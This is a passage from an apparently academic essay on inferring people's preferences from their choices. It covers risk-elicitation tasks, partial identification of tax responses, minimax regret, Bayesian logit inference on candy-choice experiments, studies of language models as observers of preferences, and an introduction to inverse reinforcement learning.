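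Picking D gives a lower and an upper limit on r, because the list includes both a safer and a riskier gamble than D. Picking A gives no upper limit, and picking F gives no lower one. Dawson used these limits directly in the statistical analysis instead of replacing each interval with a single number.

The list of gambles determines how precise the measurement is. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* used seven gambles, with prizes chosen to make each inner interval 0.45 wide. *A Theoretical and Experimental Appraisal of Five Risk Elicitation Methods* (Crosetto and Filippin, 2013) used five gambles, the riskiest of which paid €12 or nothing and had the highest average payoff. Under the same formula, everyone with an r below about 0.2 picks that gamble, including people who enjoy risk. In Dawson's list, gamble F separates the risk-lovers, and *Measuring individual risk preferences* (IZA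 World of Labor) describes this as an advantage of the task.

The intervals also depend on how people think about the money they already have. Dawson states the usual assumption, that people evaluate the prizes as if they had no other income. If they instead add the prize to £1,000 they already own, the threshold between D and E rises from 0.499 to about 17. Someone who picks E could have an r of 0.3 or of 15, depending on an assumption that the choice does not test.

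The conclusion also depends on the formula for utility. Someone who needs exactly £28 for a train ticket, and has little use for any other amount, would pick A. By the table, this person is extremely averse to risk, yet they would give up a sure £20 for an even chance of £28 or £10, which pays only £19 on average.

Goeree and García-Pola (2023), in *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion*, studied how often such mistakes happen in a longer task, where people choose ten times between a safer and a riskier gamble. On the usual interpretation, which relies on the same formula, 69% of their 72 subjects were risk-averse. They then offered the same people a gamble along with two altered versions of it. Each version replaced one of the middle prizes with a chance of the next prize up or down, leaving the average unchanged. A risk-averse person should prefer the original to both. The subjects did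 so in only 30% of cases, and their choices in the longer task did not predict whether they would.

The subjects also did not fit expected utility very well. Goeree and García-Pola ran the test with six different sets of probabilities, which should make no difference to someone who maximizes expected utility, but only two people gave the same pattern of answers every time. Crosetto and Filippin, who gave each participant one of five tasks, found that estimates of risk aversion varied greatly from task to task. An interval such as 0.499 to 0.71 is therefore best understood to mean that r lies in that range if the person maximizes expected utility with this formula and ignores other wealth.

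### A yes or no about a price

A yes-or-no question about a price puts only one limit on the chooser's value. Suppose a survey asks whether a household would pay $50 to restore a stretch of river. If the household truthfully answers yes, the restoration is worth at least $50 to it, but could be worth $51 or $5,000. If it truthfully answers no, the restoration is worth at most $50. Any other limit has to come from outside the answer. For example, the household's income could provide an upper limit after a yes, and the assumption that a cleaner river harms nobody would provide a lower limit of zero after a no.

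Asking about several prices can supply the missing limit. Banzhaf used a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians repeatedly chose between packages of ecological improvements at different prices. When a household chooses the more expensive of two packages, the extra benefits must be worth at least the extra price to that household. From such inequalities, Banzhaf inferred that one set of improvements was worth between $44 and $210 to the average household. A *mixed logit*, a standard statistical model that assumes particular distributions for people's tastes and for random influences on their choices, gave an estimate of $49. That is near the bottom of the range, so someone who saw only this estimate might reject a $100 project that the choices do not rule out.

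### From one tax system to another

Governments planning to change a tax want to know how people will respond, but have often seen each person choose under only one tax schedule. Manski (2014), in *Identification of income–leisure preferences and evaluation of income tax policy*, examined what can be predicted from such a choice if we assume only that people want more income and more leisure (all time not spent in paid work).

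In his example, a graduated tax takes 15% of income up to $50,000 and 25% of anything above that. The government proposes to replace it with a flat tax of 20%. The table shows what this would mean for someone who could earn $150,000 a year by working full time.

| Share of time worked | Income before tax | After the graduated tax | After the flat tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | $150,000 | $117,500 | $120,000 |
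| four fifths | $120,000 | $95,000 | $96,000 |
| two thirds | $100,000 | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| half | $75,000 | $61,250 | $60,000 |

Suppose this person works four fifths of the time under the graduated tax. Under the flat tax, the same hours would bring in $1,000 more, which is better than what the person chose before. Working half the time would bring in $60,000, which is worse than the $61,250 for the same hours that the person has already turned down, so the person won't switch to half time. The same argument rules out working two thirds of the time or less, so we can predict that this person will work more than that.

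We can't predict whether they will work more or less than they do now. Manski proved that the bound is sharp, meaning that nothing further follows from the assumption that more is better. If the person works half the time under the graduated tax, we can't make even this prediction. The flat tax would then cut their income at their current hours but make longer hours pay better, so any response would be consistent with some preference.

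Someone whose full-time income would be $500,000 owes the same tax under both schedules at one fifth of full-time work, where they earn $100,000. If this person works more than that now, we can predict only that they will still work more than one fifth of full time under the flat tax. People whose full-time income would be less than $100,000 pay more under the flat tax whatever hours they work, so they are certain to be worse off, but we can predict nothing about their hours.

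Economists nevertheless largely agree that higher tax rates make people work less. Manski suspects their models build in this conclusion. In these models, economists typically assume that hours worked rise or fall steadily with after-tax pay, and that everyone in a broad group would respond the same way.

To find out what such assumptions contribute, Manski simulated a population with eight wage levels, roughly like those of American men in 2011. Everyone initially paid a tax of 20% on income up to $100,000 and 30% above that, and he tried to predict revenue under a flat tax of 25%. Because he had chosen everyone's preferences, he knew the true revenue would be $9,211 per person.

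| What the analyst knows or assumes | Predicted revenue per person |
|---|---|
| wages only | $0 to $18,969 |
| also current hours, and that more is better | $593 to $18,969 |
| also that preferences are equally distributed at all wages within each of two broad wage groups | $3,744 to $14,149 |
| also that everyone's utility has the CES form | $6,883 to $10,444 |
| also that everyone in a wage group has the same elasticity of substitution | no preferences fit |

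*CES* (constant elasticity of substitution) utility functions have one number for the relative importance of income and leisure and another, the elasticity, for how readily a person replaces one with the other.

Observing everybody's hours hardly improves the prediction unless the analyst assumes that groups at different wages have a similar mix of preferences. Different wages give people different menus, so under this assumption, one group's choices are evidence of what another group would do with a different menu.

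Manski explains the calculation with a smaller case. One group could earn $150,000 a year and the other $500,000, and everyone works either full time or half time. Under the old and new taxes together, the groups face eight combinations of income and leisure. There are 40,320 ways to rank eight things without ties, but only 53 are consistent with the assumption that more is better. The unknowns are the shares of the population with each ranking. The observed choices give linear equations that those shares must satisfy, and linear programming finds the lowest and highest revenue that any solution allows.

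Even with the CES assumption, the analyst can't tell whether the reform would raise money, because the current tax revenue of $7,652 per person is inside the predicted range. Adding a common elasticity would be closer to what applied researchers usually assume, but then no preferences fit the data. That assumption was false, since elasticities varied in the simulated population. The assumptions in the other rows were true by construction. A real analyst couldn't be sure of that, and a false assumption can narrow the range as much as a true one without contradicting the data.

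### Acting on a set

An observer may have to decide for the voter without knowing the exact weights. Suppose a friend will cast the voter's proxy vote in a later election and knows only that the voter is a linear chooser whose scaled weight on defence, w₁, is between 0.2 and 0.8.

If the later choice is between the platforms (4,3) and (5,−2), the friend needs no more information. The first scores 3 + w₁ and the second scores 7w₁ − 2, so the first scores higher by 5 − 6w₁. This difference is linear in w₁, so checking the two ends of the interval is enough. It is smallest when w₁ is 0.8, where it equals 0.2. Dominitz and Manski describe a near-consensus that decision-makers should first eliminate any option if another is never worse and sometimes better. The friend can therefore drop (5,−2).

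The choice between (6,1) and (2,4) is harder because the two platforms tie when w₁ is 3/7, or about 0.43, and the vote for B is consistent with values above and below that.

| | Score if w₁ is 0.2 | Score if w₁ is 0.8 | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6,1) | 2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| (2,4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

*Regret* is the difference between the score of the option taken and that of the best available option. If the friend votes for (6,1) and w₁ is 0.2, the voter loses 3.6 − 2 = 1.6. With a vote for (2,4), the loss could be as much as 2.6, when w₁ is 0.8. The *minimax-regret* rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, here (6,1). The *maximin* rule selects the option with the highest worst-case score, here (2,4), whose score can't fall below 2.4. The friend might also average over the possible weights, but that requires probabilities, which the vote doesn't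 provide.

Another difficulty with minimax regret is that the friend has to choose a scale to compare losses under different weight vectors, because a choice reveals weights only up to a positive factor. Making the weights add up to 1 is only one option.

| Scale | Largest regret of (6,1) | Largest regret of (2,4) | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights add up to 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 | (6,1) |
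| weight on aid is 1 | 2 | 13 | (6,1) |
| weight on defence is 1 | 8 | 3.25 | (2,4) |

If we fix the weight on aid at 1, we measure every loss by the amount of aid that would make up for it. The greatest loss then falls on a voter who cares four times as much about defence as about aid and would need 13 units of aid to make up for getting (2,4). If we measure losses in units of defence, the aid enthusiast's losses look large instead, and the recommendation changes. The vote gives us no reason to prefer one scale over another. The friend's decision to drop (5,−2) doesn't depend on the scale, because (4,3) scores higher under all the possible weights, whatever positive number we multiply them by.

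Some people would avoid these complications by acting on the simplest explanation of the vote. Equal weights are a natural candidate, and they favour (6,1) by 3.5 to 3. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman recommended choosing by simplicity and fruitfulness when several hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, though he admitted that the choice would be partly arbitrary. Manski objects that he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, or that choosing them leads to good decisions. He also points out that a single prediction hides the disagreement among the hypotheses that fit. This seems right about the proxy vote, where equal weights give a clear recommendation but don't show that a voter with a w₁ of 0.3 would want the opposite. But minimax regret also needs an arbitrary convention here, unless there is an independent reason to measure the voter's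 losses on a particular scale.

The decision-maker can sometimes hedge by randomizing. If the friend votes for (6,1) with a probability of 62% and otherwise for (2,4), the largest expected regret falls to about 0.99 on the original scale. The same idea appears in research on policy, though it looks odd in a proxy vote. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes a result by Jörg Stoye about a planner who has run an experiment in one place and must decide whether to adopt the policy in another. Under minimax regret, the planner should follow the experiment's result if the effects in the two places can't differ by much compared with the experiment's sampling error. If they could differ by more, the planner should randomize to some extent, and if they could differ by a great deal, the planner should ignore the experiment. Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*,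 applied such rules to a hypothetical cut in eligibility for educational subsidies, acknowledging that this took "some leaps of faith".

### Many people who each choose once

Elections record one choice from each of many people. Suppose 30% of voters choose A, 50% choose B and 20% choose C, and we want to know how many voters care about defence only, about aid only, or about both. If we assume only that each vote is admissible, then, as before, everyone who chose B must care about both budgets, while those who chose A or C could be of any type. If we also assume that nobody regards either kind of spending as bad, A's voters can't care only about aid, and C's can't care only about defence.

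| Voters who care about | Share, with no assumption about direction | Share, if neither kind of spending is bad |
|---|---|---|
| defence only | 0 to 50% | 0 to 30% |
| aid only | 0 to 50% | 0 to 20% |
| both | 50% to 100% | 50% to 100% |
| defence, with or without aid | 50% to 100% | 80% to 100% |

To find the lower bound for any group of types, we count the people whose vote leaves only types in that group possible. For the upper bound, we count everyone whose vote leaves at least one type in the group possible. The two bounds are related by

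highest share of the group = 1 − lowest share of all the types outside the group.

For example, if neither kind of spending is bad, the 70% who voted for B or C must all care about aid, whether or not they also care about defence. So at most 30% of voters can care only about defence.

The range in each row is sharp on its own, but the rows also limit each other. In the middle column, the defence-only and aid-only shares can each be as high as 50%, but not both at once, because only half the voters chose A or C.

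Kops and colleagues also ask when the vote shares would determine the exact share of each type. In their model, people of the same type can make different choices, each with some probability. In the example, if neither kind of spending is bad, the probabilities are as follows.

| | Defence only | Aid only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| votes for A | 1 | 0 | a |
| votes for B | 0 | 0 | b |
| votes for C | 0 | 1 | c |

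Here a, b and c are positive and add up to 1. In matrix notation, p = Mπ, where M is this table, π lists the shares of the three types and p lists the parties' shares of the vote.

A *matching* pairs each type with a different option that people of that type sometimes choose. By the theorem, the type shares can't be identified if there is no matching. If there is at least one, the shares are identified for all values of the positive probabilities except a negligible set, and if there is exactly one, there are no exceptions. In the table, only voters who care about both budgets ever choose B, so the only matching pairs them with B, the defence-only voters with A and the aid-only voters with C.

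The theorem is easy to apply because it requires only the pattern of zeros, but calculating the shares also requires the probabilities. If a, b and c are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, then the 50% who voted for B are eight tenths of the voters who care about both budgets, so that type makes up 62.5% of the electorate. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.625 and 0.175, the same votes imply a share of 80%. Someone who knows only where the zeros are can conclude only that the share is between just over 50% and 100%, practically the same range as in the table of bounds.

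The special cases appear if we drop the assumption about direction. Defence-only and aid-only voters can then choose either A or C. There are now two matchings, since we can pair the defence-only voters with A and the aid-only voters with C, or the other way round. If both types choose A with the same probability, replacing one with the other doesn't change the election result, so we can't recover their separate shares.

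No matching exists with only A and B on the ballot, because there are three types and two options. Adding parties doesn't help if two types still only ever vote for A, because their votes can't separate them. The general condition, from Philip Hall's *marriage theorem*, is that any group of types must have at least as many options among them as there are types in the group.

When the shares can be calculated, they also provide evidence about individuals. With the probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, defence-only voters make up 23.75% of the electorate, and all of them vote for A. Since A received 30% of the vote, about 79% of its supporters care only about defence, although a single vote for A would not have shown whether such voters were common or rare.

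## Probable values: Bayesian inference from one choice

The vote for B rules out a defence-only voter only if voters never make mistakes. If a defence-only voter might occasionally pick B, the vote just makes it less likely that the person who cast it is one. To work out how much less likely, the observer has to assume how often each kind of voter picks each option and how common each kind is.

### A rule for choosers who err

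The usual choice is the *logit* rule, which goes back to work by Luce in 1959 and McFadden in 1974. If s(x) is the score of option x under the chooser's weights w, then

P(x | w) = exp(β s(x)) / the sum of exp(β s(y)) over every option y in the menu.

The number β is the *precision*. When β is 0, the chooser picks at random, and as β grows, the chooser picks the highest-scoring option more often. For a given β, the odds between two options depend only on the difference between their scores, so large mistakes are rarer than small ones. When β is 1, a voter who cares only about defence is 2.7 times as likely to pick A as B, which scores 1 less, and 148 times as likely to pick A as C, which scores 5 less.

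*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) interprets the same formula differently. Its choosers always take what they value most, but they also respond to features the observer can't see. If the values of those hidden features follow a Gumbel distribution, the logit rule results. On this reading, a defence-only voter who picks B has made no mistake, and may just like B's leader.

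The weights and the precision β appear in the formula only as a product, so a voter with weights (3,2) and precision 1 behaves exactly like one with weights (30,20) and precision 0.1. An observer therefore cannot tell strong preferences from careful choosing, whatever the voter chooses. In the voter examples below, the weights add up to 1 and β varies.

### Updating on a vote for B

*Bayes's rule* combines the choice with what the observer believed beforehand:

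P(w | choice) = P(choice | w) × P(w) / P(choice).

P(w) is the *prior*, the probability the observer gave to the weights before seeing the choice, and P(w | choice) is the *posterior*. P(choice | w) is the *likelihood*, which here comes from the logit rule. The denominator, the *marginal likelihood*, is the average likelihood, weighted by the prior.

Suppose the voter is equally likely to have the weights (1,0), (0.5,0.5) or (0,1). With the weights (0.5,0.5), the voter gives B a score of 4 and each rival 2.5. With either of the other weights, the voter gives B a score of 4 and their favourite party 5.

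| Precision | Chance that a defence-only voter picks B | Chance that a balanced voter picks B | Probability that the voter is balanced, after a vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

The aid-only voter picks B as often as the defence-only voter does. At precision 1, the posterior for the balanced voter is therefore 0.69 / (0.27 + 0.69 + 0.27), or 0.56.

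At any finite precision, a voter with any weight vector has some chance of choosing B, so a vote for B never reduces a weight vector's probability to zero. A strong enough prior can outweigh the evidence from the vote. If the electorate contains 999 defence-only voters for every balanced one, and nobody else, then someone who votes for B at precision 5 still has an 87% chance of being a defence-only voter who chose B by mistake.

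As β grows without limit, errors vanish and the inference reduces to the normal cone. The chance of a vote for B approaches 1 for weights strictly inside the cone and 0 for weights outside it. It approaches one half on the edges, because a voter with weights (0.8, 0.2), for example, is indifferent between A and B. If the prior covers all values of w₁ from 0 to 1, an error-free vote for B rules out values below 0.2 and above 0.8 and scales up the prior on the rest.

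It becomes harder to conclude that both budgets matter to the voter. At precision 5, a voter with weights (0.99, 0.01) picks B 0.9% of the time, and one with weights (1, 0) picks it 0.7% of the time. The vote is therefore hardly any help in distinguishing these two voters, although they belong to different types. How likely it is that the voter ignores aid, rather than caring very little about it, depends almost entirely on the prior.

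Letting choosers err also gives every choice some explanation, which can conceal a bad model. Suppose a fourth party stands at (3,3) and the voter picks it, which no nonzero weights could explain without error. At precision 5, the balanced voter makes this choice 0.7% of the time and the others less than 0.01% of the time, so the posterior for the balanced voter is 99%. A vote for B would have given exactly the same posterior. A posterior only compares these voters with each other. The low marginal likelihood, about 0.2% here, shows that none of them was likely to cast this vote.

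### What the prior contributes

The 99% in the table depends heavily on the short list of candidate voters. If we add voters with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) and make all five equally likely, the posterior for the balanced voter drops from 99% to 33%, although the vote is the same. At precision 5, both new voters vote for B more than 99% of the time, so the vote can't distinguish them from the balanced voter.

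Spreading the prior evenly over all possible weights doesn't remove the problem, because there are many ways to spread it evenly. Suppose, for simplicity, that voters make no errors. An observer who considers all values of the scaled w₁ equally likely concludes from a vote for B that w₁ has a 50% chance of being larger than w₂. Another observer considers all exchange rates w₁/w₂ between 0 and 10 equally likely. The vote leaves only the rates from 0.25 to 4, and four fifths of that range lies above 1, so this observer puts the chance at 80%. A third, who spreads the prior evenly over w₂/w₁ instead, puts it at 20%, and the vote doesn't show which of the three is right.

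So a posterior can look much sharper than the evidence behind it. The assumed precision can have the same effect. With three equally likely voters, B wins the vote 41% of the time at precision 1 and 34% of the time at precision 5, so seeing one vote for B gives little reason to prefer either value. Yet the choice between them moves the posterior from 56% to 99%. (Using the wrong model of human error has worse consequences than this, which come up later.)

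In daily life, people may base their priors about others on their own attitudes. Orhun and Urminsky found in 2013 that people's attitudes to political candidates influenced their judgments of what other voters thought of those candidates, even voters who had voted differently from them.

### Ranking 47 choices of candy

*People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) tested with 85 students whether people reason backwards from choices in this way. Each student received 47 cards, each showing some bags of candy and the one bag that somebody had taken, which always contained candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of the students got cards with electric shocks instead of candies, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

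The researchers scored each bag by adding up the values of its candies. They used the logit rule with precision 1 and gave every candy the same prior, a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 2. They then compared four ways of ranking the cards. The numbers below are rank correlations with the students' average rankings, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse order.

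| Cards ranked by | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| *absolute utility*: the average value of X in the posterior | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| *relative utility*: the posterior probability that X is the favourite | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| *likelihood*: how probable the choice is if X is the favourite | −0.51 | −0.28 |
| *marginal likelihood*: how improbable the choice is overall | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The two rankings that use all of Bayes's rule do much better than the two that use only part of it. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, an earlier paper on the candy rankings, Jern, Lucas and Kemp report that both full versions were off by an average of 2.3 places per card, compared with 7.0 for the marginal likelihood and 17.8 for the likelihood.

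Some individual cards show why. Rank 47 would be the strongest evidence for liking X, and the estimate for X starts at 4.

| Bag taken | Bags rejected | Average rank by students | Estimated value of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| {X} | {A,B,C,D} | 44.4 | 5.73 |
| {X} | {A}, {B}, {C}, {D} | 42.3 | 5.16 |
| {X} | {A,B} | 37.8 | 5.16 |
| {X} | {A} | 30.5 | 4.61 |
| {X,A,B,C} | {D} | 12.6 | 4.00 |
| {X,A} | {X,B}, {X,C}, {X,D} | 10.5 | 4.00 |
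| {X} | none | 6.3 | 4.00 |

Taking {X} over four single candies is strong evidence that someone likes X, because people who don't much like X would rarely do it. If the other candies are each worth 4, someone who values X at 6 makes this choice 65% of the time, and someone who values it at 2 makes it 3% of the time. Nearly everyone would take {X,A,B,C} over {D}, since it means getting four candies instead of one, so that choice is weak evidence. The same two people would each make it more than 99.99% of the time, so seeing it barely changes the odds between them.

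The strongest evidence comes from someone who gives up a bag of four candies for a single X. Averaged over the prior, this happens about once in 1,556 choices. The estimate for X rises by 1.73. The estimate for each rejected candy falls by the same amount, because the choice could equally reflect a dislike of those candies.

Ranking by likelihood fails on the bottom row because a person whose favourite is X is certain to take the only bag on offer, but so is everyone else. Ranking by marginal likelihood fails on the row above. A person choosing at random would take {X,A} only a quarter of the time, so the choice is fairly surprising, but the choice can't be evidence about X because every bag contains X.

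The students' judgments didn't always match the Bayesian model. They ranked cards with only one bag below cards where every bag contained X, although both kinds are equally uninformative about X. They also considered taking {X} over four separate candies stronger evidence than taking it over {A,B}, although the model's estimates are the same for both.

The choices between shocks were harder to rank, and the students disagreed more with each other. Almost anyone would take one shock over four together, so that choice is uninformative under the model, but the students ranked it near the middle. Someone who accepts shocks X, A, B and C together to avoid shock D must find X quite bearable, so this choice is the strongest evidence by absolute utility. By relative utility, the strongest evidence is choosing X over four other options of one shock each, and the students also ranked this choice first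 on average. Of the 39 students in the final analysis, 10 gave rankings close to absolute utility and 13 gave rankings close to relative utility. The other 16 students' rankings either fitted neither well or were too varied to group.

### An older principle and a case it could not settle

Psychologists already had rules for judging such choices. The best known is Jones and Davis's 1965 *principle of non-common attributes*, which holds that a choice is especially informative about an attribute that the other options lack. If only one lunch box contains an eggplant sandwich, choosing that box suggests the person likes eggplant, unless it is also the only box with a cookie.

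Newtson tested two versions of the principle in 1974. In one version, a choice is better evidence that the chooser likes X when the chosen option has fewer other distinctive attributes, and in the other, when the rejected options have more of them. Participants read about two students who had each decided to babysit for a professor instead of going to the beach or working in the library, and judged which student was more ingratiating. Newtson varied the reasons for and against each activity.

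The two versions can conflict. Suppose Rachel takes {X} over {C} and {E}, while Lee takes {X,A} over {B,C} and {D,E}. Rachel's bag contains nothing else that could explain her choice, but Lee gave up more. Newtson's participants thought the choice was stronger evidence when the person was in Rachel's position, and the principle couldn't explain why.

Jern and colleagues repeated the experiment online with candies, using Newtson's six comparisons and two new ones, with 20 people for each. The results went in the same direction as Newtson's in all six, including the conflicting case. The logit model predicts this without any rule for weighing the two versions. Suppose each candy is worth 1 or 2, with prior probabilities of 60% and 40%. Rachel's choice raises the probability that X is worth 2 to about 56%, and Lee's raises it to about 54%. If X is worth 2, neither of Rachel's alternatives can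 beat it, but one of Lee's still might, because A could be worth only 1.

A long enough list of rules can also fit people's judgments. Jern and colleagues listed ten features of a choice, such as the number of rejected bags, and fitted weights to them by regression. When they fitted the weights to some cards and predicted others, the average correlation was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, against 0.98 and 0.90 for the Bayesian model, which they hadn't fitted. But with shocks, a single feature was enough to describe 21 of the 39 students better than the Bayesian model did. I take this to mean that people use shortcuts when the inference gets difficult, and that the shortcuts differ from person to person.

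### Whether people expect others to choose perfectly

The 47 cards can't show whether the students expected others to make errors, because a model in which everyone takes the best bag gives nearly the same ranking. Jern and colleagues therefore showed 30 people eight pairs of choices that would be equally good evidence if people never erred. In some pairs, one person had made a choice once and another had made the same choice several times. The repeats add evidence only if people sometimes err, because they make it less likely that the choice was an error. In the voter example at precision 1, the balanced voter has a probability of 0.56 after one vote for B and 0.90 after three independent votes.

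In all eight pairs, the participants on average favoured the choice that is stronger evidence under the logit rule, so they evidently didn't expect choosers to be perfect maximizers. Jern and colleagues point out that this may depend on the setting, since few people would expect someone to waver between $10 and $20.

The logit rule has a known defect, which McFadden illustrated with buses. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, and then the company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The new bus should take passengers from the red one, but under the logit rule it also takes some from driving. The same thing can distort an inference from a vote. Suppose party A splits into two parties, both with the platform (5,0). At precision 1, with three equally likely voters, a vote for B now leaves the defence-only voter with a probability of 15%, down from 22% before the split.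 The voter has apparently turned down a second chance to raise defence spending, but it was the same chance twice. (If errors are slips of the pen, the extra box on the ballot does matter, and the lower figure is reasonable.)

The *probit* rule, for example, avoids this defect by drawing the hidden influences from a normal distribution and letting the analyst correlate them across similar options. On the 47 cards, it did about as well as the logit rule, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.90.

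### What children infer

Young children also take the rejected options into account. In an experiment by Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box of toys. The children then chose among a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, picking the one they thought the squirrel liked, and repeated the task with other toys. On average, they picked the disc 0.96 times out of 2 when the box held only discs, 1.29 times when half the toys were discs, and 1.67 times when 18% were. A squirrel without preferences would draw five discs in a row about one time in 32 from the box that was half discs, and about one time in 5,300 from the box that was 18% discs.

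Lucas and colleagues showed that a logit model with Bayes's rule predicts these numbers closely. It does slightly worse when the box contains only discs. Children then picked the disc somewhat more often than chance, though not significantly so, even though the squirrel had nothing else to choose. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought the squirrel was free to take nothing, and adding this option to the model improved the fit. This experiment involved repeated choices, but whether the chooser could have taken nothing is also a question when there is only one choice.

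They also use the prior to explain an earlier finding by Repacholi and Gopnik. An adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Only 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds'. A child who has mostly seen people agree about food may reasonably start by believing that everyone likes the same things. One adult's reaction to broccoli is then weak evidence against everything the child has seen. As the child sees more disagreements, the idea that people's tastes differ becomes more plausible, and the adult's own reaction becomes the best evidence of what the adult wants.

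### Language models as observers

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, gave the 47 choices to five language models from spring 2024. Because GPT-4 Turbo couldn't produce a valid ranking of all 47 at once, they had each model compare the choices in pairs, 1,081 in all, and built rankings from the results. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its rankings correlated with people's at 0.97 for candies and 0.87 for shocks. When it answered immediately, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.51. Its immediate answers about candies also correlated more strongly with the marginal likelihood (0.77) than with absolute utility (0.59), so it seems to have responded partly to how surprising a choice was.

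Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, interpret choices as if others were rational, where "rational" includes the errors of the logit rule. The ranking of the 47 cards would be nearly the same if choosers were perfect maximizers, so a high correlation can't show how much error a model allows for. Their other experiment is better evidence that the models overestimate how rational people are. In 9,831 problems, they asked the models to predict which of two gambles people would take. GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, nearly always predicted the gamble with the higher average payoff (a correlation of 0.94), but people's choices followed that rule much less closely (0.48).

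Ranking choices by strength of evidence is easier than using them to predict what somebody will do next. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested prediction in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using simulated travellers who chose among three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. Each traveller had a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each feature, with at least one weight that wasn't zero, which allows 624 combinations. The travellers never erred, so an ideal Bayesian observer with an even prior rules out every combination that doesn't fit the observed choice. The table shows how often different observers predicted the traveller's choice from three new flights, where guessing would succeed a third of the time.

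| Observer | After one observed choice | After five |
|---|---|---|
| ideal Bayesian | 58% | 81% |
| people (with 48 of the travellers) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the travellers' true choices | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the ideal observer's guesses | 57% | 76% |

The 58% is a useful benchmark because it is the highest score anyone could get from one choice in this setting. People and untrained models scored much lower. One reason, according to *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026), is that untrained models often assume everyone wants the cheapest option, whatever the traveller chose. Training on the ideal observer's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. No observer could yet know the weights that determine the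 right answers, so the guesses reflect only what an observer could reasonably conclude from the choices seen so far.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) decoded probabilities for the traveller's weights from the trained Gemma models' internal activity and compared them with the ideal observer's. The probabilities decoded from the model trained on guesses were closer to the ideal observer's, and that model's recommendations were about as good as those probabilities allowed. The model trained on true answers carried more information about the traveller than it used in its recommendations. When the model trained on guesses erred, it tended to favour the ideal observer's second choice over the third, as the logit rule describes.

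Other researchers use language models to supply inputs to Bayes's rule, such as the prior, and leave the updating to the rule. In *Agentic-Priors* (2026), a language model estimates quantities such as how much a particular user would pay for a feature. These estimates become the prior for the weights in a logit model, and the user's choices then update that prior. Having the language model predict the choices directly was never significantly better than this method, and was up to 18 percentage points less accurate.

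Language models can also help to identify the options a chooser had. Outside the laboratory, an observer often sees what people did but not what else they could have done. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who share one burrito at a food truck. Sharing suggests that they are close, unless the truck had only one burrito left or they had run out of money. The paper uses language models to propose the alternatives that people would probably have in mind in such situations. Standard tests skip this step by stating the options in advance.

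## Inferring a reward function from one demonstration of behaviour

Much of what people do takes many steps, and each step changes which options come next. A driver's early turn may make sense only because of a later one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of inferring someone's goals from such behaviour. Rudolf Kalman studied a version of it in 1964, when he asked whether the best way of controlling a system reveals the cost function it minimizes. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng treated it formally in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate it to the study of revealed preferences in economics, which also infers preferences from behaviour.

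The usual setting is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the chooser takes an *action* in the current *state*, and these two alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. With a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. A *policy* specifies an action, or probabilities over actions, for every state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring the reward function from a policy or a sample of behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning is the task of finding a good policy for a given reward function.

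### A policy as one choice from a menu

Suppose a finance minister takes office in a country without an aid ministry. Each year the minister can either *arm*, which raises defence spending by 2.5, or *build* an aid ministry, which takes the whole year and leaves no money for anything else. The ministry is permanent, and once it exists, the minister chooses every year between raising both budgets by 4 and raising aid alone by 5. The discount factor is ½.

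| What the minister does | Discounted total for defence | Discounted total for aid |
|---|---|---|
| arms every year | 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5 | 0 |
| builds, then raises both | 2 + 1 + … = 4 | 4 |
| builds, then raises aid alone | 0 | 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 5 |

These totals equal the platforms of parties A, B and C. If the reward for a year is a weighted sum of that year's increases, the discounted total reward is the same weighted sum of the totals in the table. A minister therefore chooses among policies as a linear voter with the same weights chooses among parties. If the minister builds and then raises both budgets, the compatible weights form the same normal cone as for a vote for B, with a scaled w₁ between 0.2 and 0.8.

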